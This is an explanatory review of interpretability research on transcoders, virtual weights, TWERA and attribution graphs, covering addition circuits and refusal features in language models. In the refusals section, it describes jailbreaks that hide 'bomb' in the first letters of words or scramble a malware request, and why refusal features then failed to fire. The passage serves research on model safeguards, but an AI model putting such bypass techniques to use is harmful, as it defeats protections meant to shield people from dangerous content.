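Using neurons instead of features would avoid transcoder error, because neurons' connections come directly from the model. But it would not solve the density problem in the one-layer transformer. A table for the model's 1,024 neurons, rather than the 4,096 features, would still have about 240 million entries. The neurons' connections to tokens and logits would also pass through the same 256 dimensions, so they could contain interference too.

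### What limits the transfer to large models

None of the six families connects one transcoder feature to another, because the model has only one MLP layer. The study therefore demonstrates interference between tokens, features and logits, but not in the feature-to-feature weights that make up most of the table for a larger model. Using a one-layer model does make interference easier to identify. The link from "IN" to "utions" joins two known pieces of text, so a badly chosen feature can't explain why it is strange. In a deep model, a strange connection between two features might be interference or might mean that the researcher misunderstood one of them.

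Depth also makes effectiveness harder to calculate. A feature's effect on the logits is a fixed list of numbers in the one-layer model, but in a deeper model it also depends on later layers and normalisation, so it changes with the prompt. The calculation would have to track these changes for every weight on every token. The largest CLT for 18L has about 140,000 times as many virtual weights as the one-layer model. Turner and colleagues think their measures may be useful for effects on logits in other models, but that the measures do not scale well to the largest models for the remaining families.

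There is some evidence that substitutes that take less computation, such as TWERA, are informative about large models. In an informal update from May 2026, researchers at Anthropic used TWERA to list the later features that a given feature connects to. With these lists, a language model became modestly better at predicting which of several similar-looking features, if suppressed, would change the answer to a prompt.

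## How well do global weights predict what happens on one prompt?

Some agreement between global weights and attribution graphs follows from the definitions, so finding it would tell us nothing about the model. Inside the local replacement model, the edge from a source feature to a target feature at the same token is

$$A_{s\to t} = \frac{a_s V_{st}}{\sigma} + \text{attention-direct part}.$$

The first term is the residual-direct part, where σ is the normalisation factor, and it has this form on every prompt. ERA is essentially an average of these residual-direct parts, so it also matches the graphs by construction, at least on the data used to compute it.

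On a new prompt, researchers still have to measure how much of an edge comes through attention, whether the source feature's contribution changes the target feature's activation, and whether the original model responds as the replacement model does.

### Why an exact weight can still mispredict

The table below shows one connection, with a virtual weight of 2, on four invented prompts. The target's activation is its total input minus 5, or zero if that is negative, and σ is 1.

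| Prompt | Source activation | Source's residual-direct part | Source's attention-direct part | Other inputs | Target activation | Target activation without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | −7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The source feature matters as much as its weight suggests only on the first prompt. On the second, it is inactive, which is by far the most common case because features are sparse. On the third, another input keeps the target feature below its threshold. On the fourth, attention heads that attend to the source's own token nearly cancel the residual-direct part of the edge. If the source were at an earlier token, the whole edge would come through attention.

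Co-activation scores average over such cases. A source with a TWERA score of 1 may contribute 10 on a tenth of the tokens where its target fires and nothing on the rest, so its contribution is never 1. To find the actual contribution, a researcher has to run the model on the prompt, and can then compute the whole edge.

The table also assumes that the transcoder computes what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt on which this assumption fails badly. The prompt asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware, disguising the request with erratic capitals and scrambled words, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph cannot show what activated the features behind the refusal. Even on the ordinary prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", only 61% of the influence on the output traces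 back to the input tokens in the graph from the largest CLT. The remaining 39% starts in error nodes, which global weights don't describe. With ordinary transcoders, only 37% traces back to the input tokens.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to compare virtual weights, ERA or TWERA with the edges of attribution graphs across a dataset. Such a study would need graphs for many prompts outside the sample used to calculate the scores, and would test how well each score ranks the edges into a given target. It would have to compare whole edges, because the residual-direct part agrees with the weights by construction. It would also need a baseline that ranks edges by the source's activation alone, to show how much the weights add.

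The closest comparison of this kind covers a single prompt, "The team completed all". Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the strongest fixed connections of a layer 20 feature that fires on "all" in Gemma-2-2B with the feature's edges in an attribution graph. Two strong connections, from features in layers 18 and 16, appeared in both. The layer 18 feature also had a first-layer input that appeared in both, although this input contributed far less than the embedding of "all". The graph contained other edges that depended on the preceding words.

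The researchers treat this as support for their assumption that unusually large weights tend to hold across contexts, but concede that they can't guarantee this for every text containing "all". The example is favourable because a feature for a single word depends little on context. The overlap also doesn't include the feature's misleading de-embedding.

Researchers at Anthropic tested TWERA against the results of interventions on two CLT features. Both features fire on green-related text, promote green-related tokens, and are active when the model has to name the colour of grass. In the TWERA lists of later features, the first connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, and the second to features for colour names, including one for saying "green". On the grass prompt, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the first had no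 effect. The researchers then used the first feature's list to guess a prompt on which it would matter. When they asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and 1 means it always ranked it last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

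| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus top tokens by logit weight | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus later features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The TWERA lists helped more than the logit weights did, but the predictions were still far from reliable, and the test covered only ten groups. The test measures a feature's overall effect on the answer, as judged by a language model reading a list. It doesn't show whether any particular connection on that list was active on the prompt.

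### Tests of prompt-level graphs

The closest quantitative evidence comes from intervention experiments in the 2025 circuit-tracing paper, but these test prompt-level graphs, not global weights. Global weights leave out everything specific to the prompt, so they are unlikely to predict better than those graphs.

Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and recorded how much the features downstream changed, relative to their original activations. They compared each change with the removed feature's influence on the downstream feature, a score that adds up all the paths between the two in the graph. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or the reverse. The influence score uses the absolute value of every edge, and the researchers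 took the absolute value of every change, so the experiment doesn't test whether the graphs correctly distinguish promotion from suppression.

Some of this agreement was nearly inevitable because the researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions. The edge and the intervention then use the same decoder vectors, encoder vector and attention patterns, so removing a source changes the input of a directly connected target by about the amount given by the edge. Ameisen and colleagues describe direct interactions as "nearly forced to be confirmed" under these conditions. The agreement becomes exact if the intervention extends to the layer where the target reads its input.

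Indirect effects are the real test of a graph. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B and that B excites C. Suppressing A lowers B almost automatically, so an experiment that confirms a single virtual weight with attention frozen mostly shows that the weight was calculated correctly. Whether C also falls depends on how the original model's later layers respond.

Indirect effects matter for predicting outputs too. On a sample of 20 prompts, the researchers also measured how much removing each feature changed the model's output probabilities. The feature's influence through all paths predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. A virtual weight describes only one step of a path. In single-prompt graphs, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

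In another experiment, the researchers made the same change to the residual stream of 18L and its local replacement model at one token, for example by altering an earlier feature, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction and 0 that they are perpendicular. The paper's appendix gives a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest CLT. Even at 0.8, a predicted change scaled to the best possible length would miss 36% of the squared length of the actual change, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

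The agreement weakened over further layers. The size of the changes diverged far more than their direction, especially with large CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model holds the normalisation factors constant, while the original model recalculates them. Ordinary transcoders scored broadly the same on direction. Both models again ran with frozen attention, so the figures exclude any errors that would arise when an intervention changes where the heads attend.

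Most interventions in the paper's case studies worked as the graphs predicted, which looks better than these numbers, but the case studies made coarser predictions. The researchers usually altered several related features at once, looked only at the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. They also often had to push feature activations well below zero. For example, 18L completes the acronym in the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the sign of a feature for saying "A" as the second letter changed this answer only slightly, and the effect became clear only at five times that strength.

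### Do different inputs use the same circuits?

ERA and TWERA combine many prompts into one score per connection. This works best if the model uses the same connections whenever it performs the same task. Three studies from 2026 tested whether it does, though mostly with circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers, not transcoder features.

How well global weights predict what happens on one prompt depends strongly on the size of the units. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, and found circuits from 1,000 examples of each. Each example's circuit was the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores, and the task's shared circuit was the units that appeared in at least half of the examples'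 circuits. The shared circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit when the units were heads and MLP layers, but only 3.9% when they were single neurons.

The high figure comes partly from using coarse units. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP layers, so a circuit contains about 23 of them. In the Gemma models, over 90% of circuit components were MLP layers, and the 2B model has only 26 of those, so nearly any two circuits must overlap. The shared circuits were not specific to their tasks, since removing one task's circuit hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did. For neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, so the few neurons that recur across examples matter for the task, but they make up very little of what the model uses on any one example.

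In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, so they did not combine the specificity of small units with the consistency of large ones. Ameisen and colleagues had seen something similar with CLT features. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature for saying "during" covered only some of the contexts. A strong connection into one of these features may therefore be irrelevant on another prompt with the same answer, where a different feature promotes that answer.

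Averaging can also merge separate mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks on purpose. One was addition, and the other was to recall which object is in which box. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by averaging the attribution of every connection between components over the examples and keeping the top 5%. They then measured how much of the model's behaviour each circuit reproduced by itself, with 1 for all of it and 0 for none:

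| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit for each task fails on the other task's examples, but the circuit from the mixture works on both. It mostly combines the other two. Of its connections, 15% belong only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, 28% to both and 2% to neither. A good score on the whole dataset therefore doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism.

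The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant works on another. They ran 136 comparisons across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both circuits worked on both variants in 43 comparisons, only one worked on the other variant in 86, and neither did in seven. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that position but 0.27 on the eighth. Franco and colleagues similarly found that circuits for choosing the right name fall into groups by sentence structure.

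But circuits that look different can work the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied how five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, copy sequences of tokens. After "A B C D … A B C", for instance, the model should predict "D". The researchers used four groups of tokens, from rare to common, and a mixed control group. They searched for a circuit three times for each group and model, which gave 75 circuits.

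The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for one group also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches on the same group also returned different circuits that did the same job. The researchers conclude that the search picks one of many equivalent circuits. As a check, they trained small transformers to copy after one cue and answer from memory after another. The same tests found a real difference in these models.

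The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues varied only how common the tokens were, while Rai and colleagues changed the structure of the prompts. Their most similar tasks gave similar results, with all nine of Rai and colleagues' comparisons on repeated sequences transferring in both directions. Both studies also show that shared connections poorly predict shared mechanisms. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

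Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that many evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of every selected component, including those that the search rejected. This raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test of global weights would have to keep or remove individual connections, because keeping all of a source feature's connections would hide errors in the weights. The study's results don't show whether different inputs use different features, because its circuits treat each head or MLP layer as one unit.

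The main risk with ERA and TWERA is that they can suggest a path that no prompt uses. Suppose feature M is active in both recipes and chemistry papers. In recipes, feature A activates M, but a later feature C stays below its threshold. In chemistry papers, feature B activates M, and M activates C. Averaging over both kinds of text can give high scores to the connections from A to M and from M to C, which together look like a path from A to C.

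To address this, Rai and colleagues group the examples by their attribution patterns before averaging, and find a separate circuit for each group. Researchers could calculate TWERA the same way. Each group's scores would probably better predict what happens on prompts from that group, but they would rest on fewer tokens and hold for a narrower range of text. Because raw virtual weights are not averages, they don't need this grouping, but they also don't show which of the possible paths a given prompt will use.

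## What have global graphs revealed about language models?

Researchers have used global weights to map how a language model adds two-digit numbers and how it recognises harmful requests. Beyond a few such cases, they have mostly found the connections hard to understand.

### Two-digit addition

Ameisen and colleagues studied prompts of the form "calc: 36+59=" for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers all 10,000 of these prompts correctly, and 18L answers 98.6% correctly. The researchers focused on the "=" token, where the model predicts the answer.

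For each feature, they plotted its activation at this token on all 10,000 prompts, in a square with one of the two added numbers on each axis. A diagonal line in the plot means the feature depends on the sum, and a regular grid of points means it depends on the last digits. Within this domain, the plot describes the feature completely, so nobody has to guess its meaning from example texts.

The researchers first traced an attribution graph for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph has one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. In the table, "_6" means any number ending in 6 and "~36" means any number near 36.

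| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Operand features, on the numbers themselves | ~30 and ~59 | _6 and _9 |
| Add features | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Lookup features | ~36 + ~60 | _6 + _9 |
| Sum features | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Attention heads carry information about the two numbers to the "=" token, where the later stages happen. A third path has intermediate precision. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

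Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time. Reversing the _6 features weakened the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the _9 features gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so they warn against overinterpreting the exact digits. Reversing the low-precision operand features disrupted the size path but not the last digit.

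### Why addition needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for the operand features to activate the sum features directly. Ameisen and colleagues use what they call the parallelogram constraint to show why this can't work. Suppose that the two numbers make separate contributions to a feature's input, which add up:

$$h(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c.$$

Then for any four numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *w*,

$$h(x,y) + h(z,w) = h(x,w) + h(z,y),$$

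because both sides contain the same terms. If the feature is active on *x* + *y* and on *z* + *w*, both inputs on the left are above its threshold. The two inputs on the right have the same total, so at least one of them must be above the threshold too.

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It would then also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. So no feature can detect a sum of 5 in a single step from the two numbers.

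A feature for _6 + _9 doesn't have this problem. Swapping the second numbers in 16 + 29 and 36 + 59 gives 16 + 59 and 36 + 29, which still combine a 6 with a 9. For example, a first number ending in 6 and a second number ending in 9 could each add 1 to the feature's input, with a threshold of 1.5, so that only sums with both activate it. A later feature for "the sum ends in 5" can then have a positive weight from every lookup feature whose digits add up to a number ending in 5, and fire when any one of them is active.

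The argument assumes that attention and normalisation don't change from one sum to the next. The real circuit may also be less tidy than the table suggests. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the _6 + _9 feature as responding to the two digits in either order. By the same constraint, a feature active on both 6 + 9 and 9 + 6 must also be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9, unless the contributions aren't additive or there is an intermediate feature.

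### What the global map adds

The graph for 36+59 shows how the model handles one pair of last digits, 6 and 9. Four other pairs also give a sum ending in 5: 0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, and 7 and 8. A researcher could trace a separate graph for each pair, but fixed weights show the pairs together.

Ameisen and colleagues mapped the raw virtual weights between all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts (2,931 features in 18L). The map has the same stages as the graph for 36+59, with add features leading to lookup features and then to sum features. But it also contains connections that the model doesn't use for 36+59. For instance, features for saying a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 7 + 8 as well as from those for 6 + 9.

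The map also shows that features can affect the answer directly, without going through a later stage. The _6 + _9 feature raises the scores of answers ending in 5, and the low-precision features raise the scores of answers in the right range. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers. The model therefore seems to combine several partial rules instead of following one procedure from start to finish.

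Nikankin and colleagues had already found such rules in neurons and called them a "bag of heuristics". Ameisen and colleagues use the term "graph of heuristics" because the virtual weights show how simple rules about the inputs feed into more complex ones about the output. They also compare their results with those of Kantamneni and Tegmark, who described numbers in language models using periodic functions. Many CLT features fit that description, but some do not. One promotes numbers that start with 9, and another promotes "simple" numbers, such as small numbers, multiples of 100, and 360.

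Addition suits virtual weights unusually well. Virtual weights describe connections at a single token, and once attention heads have brought the two numbers to the "=" token, the rest of the computation happens there. The map leaves out the earlier transfer through attention. But it may be fairly common for the later computation to happen at one token. Lindsey and colleagues found that many of their pruned attribution graphs have features from every layer at the final token but only early-layer features at the tokens before it.

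The evidence for the map as a whole is weaker than the evidence for the single graph. The researchers judged by inspection that most of its connections make sense, but they don't give a percentage. Their interventions tested the paths for 36+59, but not the connections for other pairs of digits. They also don't report whether the map alone could predict the model's answers to the 10,000 sums, including the 1.4% that 18L gets wrong.

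### The same feature outside arithmetic

The _6 + _9 feature is also active in text with no explicit sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active at the point in a table of astronomical measurements where the model had to predict the minute an observation period ended. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and this one began at minute 6, so the likely answer was 45.

In another example, the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that the researchers recognised from simple addition prompts, along with features for journals founded around 1960 or in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the _6 + _9 features with _9 + _9 features, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected,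 since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

This supports the idea that some fixed connections perform the same function in very different texts. A map restricted to addition prompts can't show this, because it leaves out the features that detect journals or astronomical tables. The researchers found these uses by reading texts that activate the feature, then traced one of them, the citation, on a single prompt.

The same connection can also have a different role when the sum is only an intermediate step. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27, although the features for 4 + 5 still promote the answer "9". Other features respond to the type of expression and help activate a second path, which uses 9 as an input to the multiplication. A positive weight from "4 + 5" to "9" is therefore correct, but we can't infer from it that the model will answer 9.

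### Harmful requests and refusals

Researchers can list every two-digit sum but not every harmful request. To study refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues therefore used TWERA, which corrects virtual weights with co-activation statistics. They started from a general "harmful request" feature and followed its connections in both directions.

The features that feed into the general feature for harmful requests often represent specific harms, such as backdoors in computer systems. These specific features are mostly active in ordinary documents like those used for pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The general feature and others like it are active on many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations between a human and an AI assistant. Their forward connections lead to refusal features in later layers.

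Lindsey and colleagues then checked the map against attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from the Sorry Bench dataset. They ranked features by average influence across these graphs. Several dozen were consistently influential when the model refused, and they also had strong global connections to one another. Their decoder vectors fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal involves more than a single yes-or-no direction in the residual stream.

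The comparison supports the choice of features more than the individual connections between them. Features that are regularly active in refusals are likely to be active together, which raises the TWERA scores of their connections. A stricter test would be to remove particular connections from features for specific harms to the general feature and check whether the model still refuses.

The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning (later training on examples of good behaviour) connects them to a general feature that triggers refusals. They also found that transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a transcoder is unlikely to learn features that are rarely active in its training data, even if the language model has them. Comparing the connections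 before and after fine-tuning would test the hypothesis more directly.

A jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, shows what such a map can miss. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words and asked how to make a bomb. The model spelled out the word and began to answer before it refused. When "bomb" first appeared in its answer, features for bombs and for requests for instructions were active, but features for harmful requests were at most weakly active.

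Lindsey and colleagues suspected that attention had failed to combine the word with the request. They artificially activated a "make a bomb" feature at that token, at ten times its later strength. This activated the "harmful request" features and could make the model refuse immediately. The connection to refusal therefore existed, but the "make a bomb" feature had been inactive at that token. A global map would be the same for the jailbreak as for the direct request, which the model refuses at once.

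The fixed weights to output tokens also showed that some late-layer features in the same model are active just before a particular word but have strong negative weights to it. One of them lowers the score of "Austin" in contexts where "Austin" is the likely next word. Another suppresses "rabbit" but promotes fragments such as "ra" and "bit". A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate these features would probably conclude that they promote the word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know the features' exact role or why they are common only in late layers.

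### Early work on GPT-2 small

Fixed connections between features had already helped to explain smaller circuits in 2024, as in Dunefsky and colleagues' study of the greater-than task. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* combined transcoders for the MLP layers of GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders for its attention outputs. The paper uses the term "edge invariance" to mean that the weight between two features stays the same across inputs. If a feature's main source is active in a new text, the feature will probably be active too, unless the text also activates something that suppresses it.

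The paper's "local" circuits explain an intermediate feature and its end-to-end circuits explain an output score, but neither kind maps the model across a whole dataset.

The clearest local circuit detects text inside square brackets. An opening-bracket feature in the first MLP layer activates an "in brackets" feature in the next attention layer, and a closing-bracket feature suppresses it. Most of this information passes through one attention head, which attends to brackets regardless of the current token. The researchers tested the circuit on the string "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4". At the "3", which follows one closing bracket but is still inside the outer pair, the opening-bracket feature contributed 314% of the "in brackets" feature's activation. Negative contributions, mainly from the closing bracket, offset the excess.

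This circuit comes close to a general rule because the head's attention depends little on the rest of the text. The results were different for a task in which the model has to choose the right name. The researchers compared "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the same sentence starting "When John and Mary". The answer is "Mary" in both cases, and both circuits involve the same attention heads, but they consist of completely different features.

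In the second sentence, the model finds "Mary" through a feature for a name that comes after "and". In the first, "Mary" comes before "and", so the model instead uses a feature for the likely main topic of the text. A map built from only one of the sentences would miss the mechanism used in the other. The paper acknowledges that its analysis is specific to certain inputs and might not generalise.

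### Graphs in other kinds of models

Researchers have also applied transcoders to models of cells and images, though not always to produce a global graph. In *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on a model that identifies cell types from a list of gene names, ordered mainly by how active each gene is in the cell. Their formula includes the fixed virtual weights, but they multiplied these by activations to trace a circuit for a single cell from a human heart.

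The model correctly identified this cell as an endothelial cell, a type that lines blood vessels. Three genes that contributed strongly to the circuit, *VWF*, *PTPRB* and *SPARCL1*, have well-known links to such cells. But many other features in the circuit responded to the wording of the prompt rather than to genes. Hosokawa and colleagues randomly sampled 20 features from one layer and could consistently link only seven to a specific gene or gene family. Replacing all the MLP layers with transcoders also raised the loss from 2.48 to 4.63, while removing the MLP layers raised it to 12.67. The circuit plausibly explains this one prediction but does not show how the model classifies cells in general.

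In image models, *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* reads circuits from the weights, but Ding and colleagues rebuild the circuit for every image from activations and gradients. They also interpret each feature in the context of the image. For example, a feature that responds to both redness and circles gets the label "red" if the image contains no circle. This makes individual circuits easier to read, but it would be hard in a global graph, where each feature needs a description that holds for all images.

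### Why most global connections are hard to understand

Ameisen and colleagues, who produced the addition map, also report the main negative result in the same paper. When they looked at global weights more widely, they found most of the connections between features difficult to understand. They don't report how many connections made sense, so this is an overall judgement, as is their more positive one about addition.

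The two main explanations are interference and missing connections through attention heads. Both problems were smaller in the successful cases. The addition map covers a narrow domain, and its steps happen at one token. The refusal map uses TWERA to reduce interference and covers only the surroundings of one feature.

Solving both problems might not make a complete map readable. In the one-layer transformer that Turner and colleagues studied, tens of millions of weights remained after pruning. Graphs for single prompts are also hard to understand, even though they include attention and leave out inactive features. After pruning, they often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

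A connection may also make no sense because the transcoder produces the original model's outputs in a different way than the original model does. Interventions on the original model can detect such errors for one prompt, but checking a whole map this way would take very many experiments.

### Feature splitting

Even a correct connection may be too specific to be useful. In feature splitting, a transcoder represents one concept with many narrower features. This is why Ameisen and colleagues found no single "say during" feature active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". The features also became more specific as the CLT grew, so although a larger CLT reproduces the model's outputs better, it makes this problem worse.

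Feature splitting multiplies connections. If a transcoder splits one concept into six features and a later concept into eight, one connection between the concepts becomes up to 48 virtual weights. Each weight may apply in only a few contexts, and none shows the general rule.

A related problem is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a more general one. For example, a general feature for US cities might respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles. On a global map, a connection from this feature would make it look as if the model treats these two cities differently, even if other features provide the same connection for them.

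Researchers often deal with splitting by combining similar features by hand. For example, an attribution graph for the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" has three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. The model has to produce the group's initials, so only the word's first letter matters here, and the researchers treat the three features as one.

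But the right grouping depends on the prompt. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to law and government in Texas. When the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, only the feature's link to Texas matters, but on another prompt its link to law might matter more. A global map would need groups that work across all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically by their decoder vectors or their connections, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed. They expect a solution to require transcoders with features at several levels of generality.

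The important features can vary considerably between prompts even when the task stays the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified 27 features in the parts of the circuit that seemed to be shared between languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three pruned graphs. Counting shared features or connections therefore probably underestimates how general a mechanism is, since different features may do the same job on different prompts.

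### Mislabelled features

A graph is also hard to understand if the labels on its features are wrong. Ameisen and colleagues could check their labels for addition features, which is rarely possible, because plots of all 10,000 sums show exactly when each feature is active. They found that they had made many mistakes when labelling features from example texts alone.

For instance, they had mistaken a _6 + _9 feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5. This is an easy mistake because a number ending in 5 tends to follow wherever the feature is active. But it would hide the most interesting step in the circuit, which is how the model gets from the digits to their sum. The connection from "_6 + _9" to "the sum ends in 5" would look like a connection between two copies of the same feature.

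They also had trouble telling apart low-precision features of different scales. Some features seemed to respond only to a few particular numbers, but those numbers may just have been common in the dataset.

Most features have no equivalent of the addition plots. The labels on the refusal map depend on example texts, and Ameisen and colleagues expect that dozens of slightly different refusal features would be much harder to distinguish than features for numbers. They suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" cover several specialised roles at different depths of the model. The refusal map, in which specific harms lead to a general feature and then to a refusal, may therefore look simple partly because of its labels.

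## Can models or transcoders be trained to have fewer connections?

Turner and colleagues filtered the virtual weights of their trained one-layer model, but tens of millions remained. The alternative is to train for fewer connections. Filtering can only delete weights, whereas training can also change the features, or the language model itself, so that fewer weights are needed. However, the result may no longer describe the model researchers wanted to understand.

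A feature typically depends slightly on many earlier features, and these weak dependencies can add up. Suppose a feature receives 0.05 units of input from each of 100 earlier features. Each contribution is negligible, but deleting all of them removes 5 units. Training for fewer connections might instead produce a single earlier feature that supplies all 5 units.

### Transcoders with masked weights

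Drori (2025), in *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a six-layer open model. The replacement model has a CLT for the MLP layers and sparse autoencoders for the attention layers. Each virtual weight $V_{st}$ has a mask value $m_{st}$ of 0 or 1, which is the same for every prompt. Leaving out biases, a target's activation is

$$\tilde a_t = f\Big(\sum_s m_{st}\,V_{st}\,\tilde a_s\Big),$$

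where *f* is the activation function and $\tilde a_s$ is a source activation computed in the same way. The calculation runs upwards from the first layer, so later features don't read the original model's residual stream. They do all receive a direct contribution from the input to the first layer, which Drori left unmasked. The network also borrows the original model's attention patterns and normalisation factors.

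A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient. Training therefore adjusts a soft value between 0 and 1 for each weight, rounds it to get the mask, and calculates gradients as if the rounding had not happened. A penalty pushes the masks towards zero. Training also runs the dictionaries in the ordinary way, on the original model's activations, and reduces the reconstruction error of both versions. Drori argues that using the masked version alone would let early errors compound and make training unstable. The masked network might also learn to produce the right activations by a different mechanism from the original model's.

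This approach trains the weights using reconstruction error, so it should remove large weights between features that are never active together. Unlike ERA and TWERA, it can still keep useful inhibitory weights.

The results were preliminary. Reconstruction error fell as Drori allowed more connections, but even with many connections it stayed well above that of ordinary dictionaries, because each layer received the errors of the layers before it. Many features were never active, including in the ordinary dictionaries that Drori trained for comparison. In a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature, many features and connections looked interpretable, such as a feature that responded to capitalised words after "of". But Drori doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, though without comparing the two. Drori expected obvious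 gains only below about 20 connections per feature.

Memory is another obstacle, because the method needs a mask value for every virtual weight, and the largest CLT for 18L has 47 trillion of them. Drori suggests using co-activation statistics to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature and training masks only for those. This would reduce the number of mask values to about 10 billion if each feature had 1,000 candidates in total. It would also bring back a weakness of co-activation scores, since a source that always silences its target would never become a candidate.

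Feature splitting also limits how sparse the connections can get, since a target that depends on animals in general may need hundreds of connections from features for particular animals. A single broad "animal" feature could replace those connections, but the specific features may still be needed elsewhere in the model, and a dictionary with both would represent the same information twice.

A mask also doesn't stop a CLT from collapsing several steps of the original model into one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit. A masked CLT could have the same problem even with few connections.

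### Features that predict the next layer's features

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, November 2026) encourages concentrated connections without masking any. The method first trains each layer's features to predict the residual stream after the next layer. It then allows only half as many active features and trains each layer's features to predict the *features* one layer later, working backwards from the output.

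The virtual weights between neighbouring layers show the effect. In GPT-2 small, a feature's five largest outgoing weights made up 49.5% of the total size of its outgoing weights with the new method, compared with 31.5% for a CLT and 26.8% for an ordinary transcoder. The new method had the highest concentration on all eight models tested.

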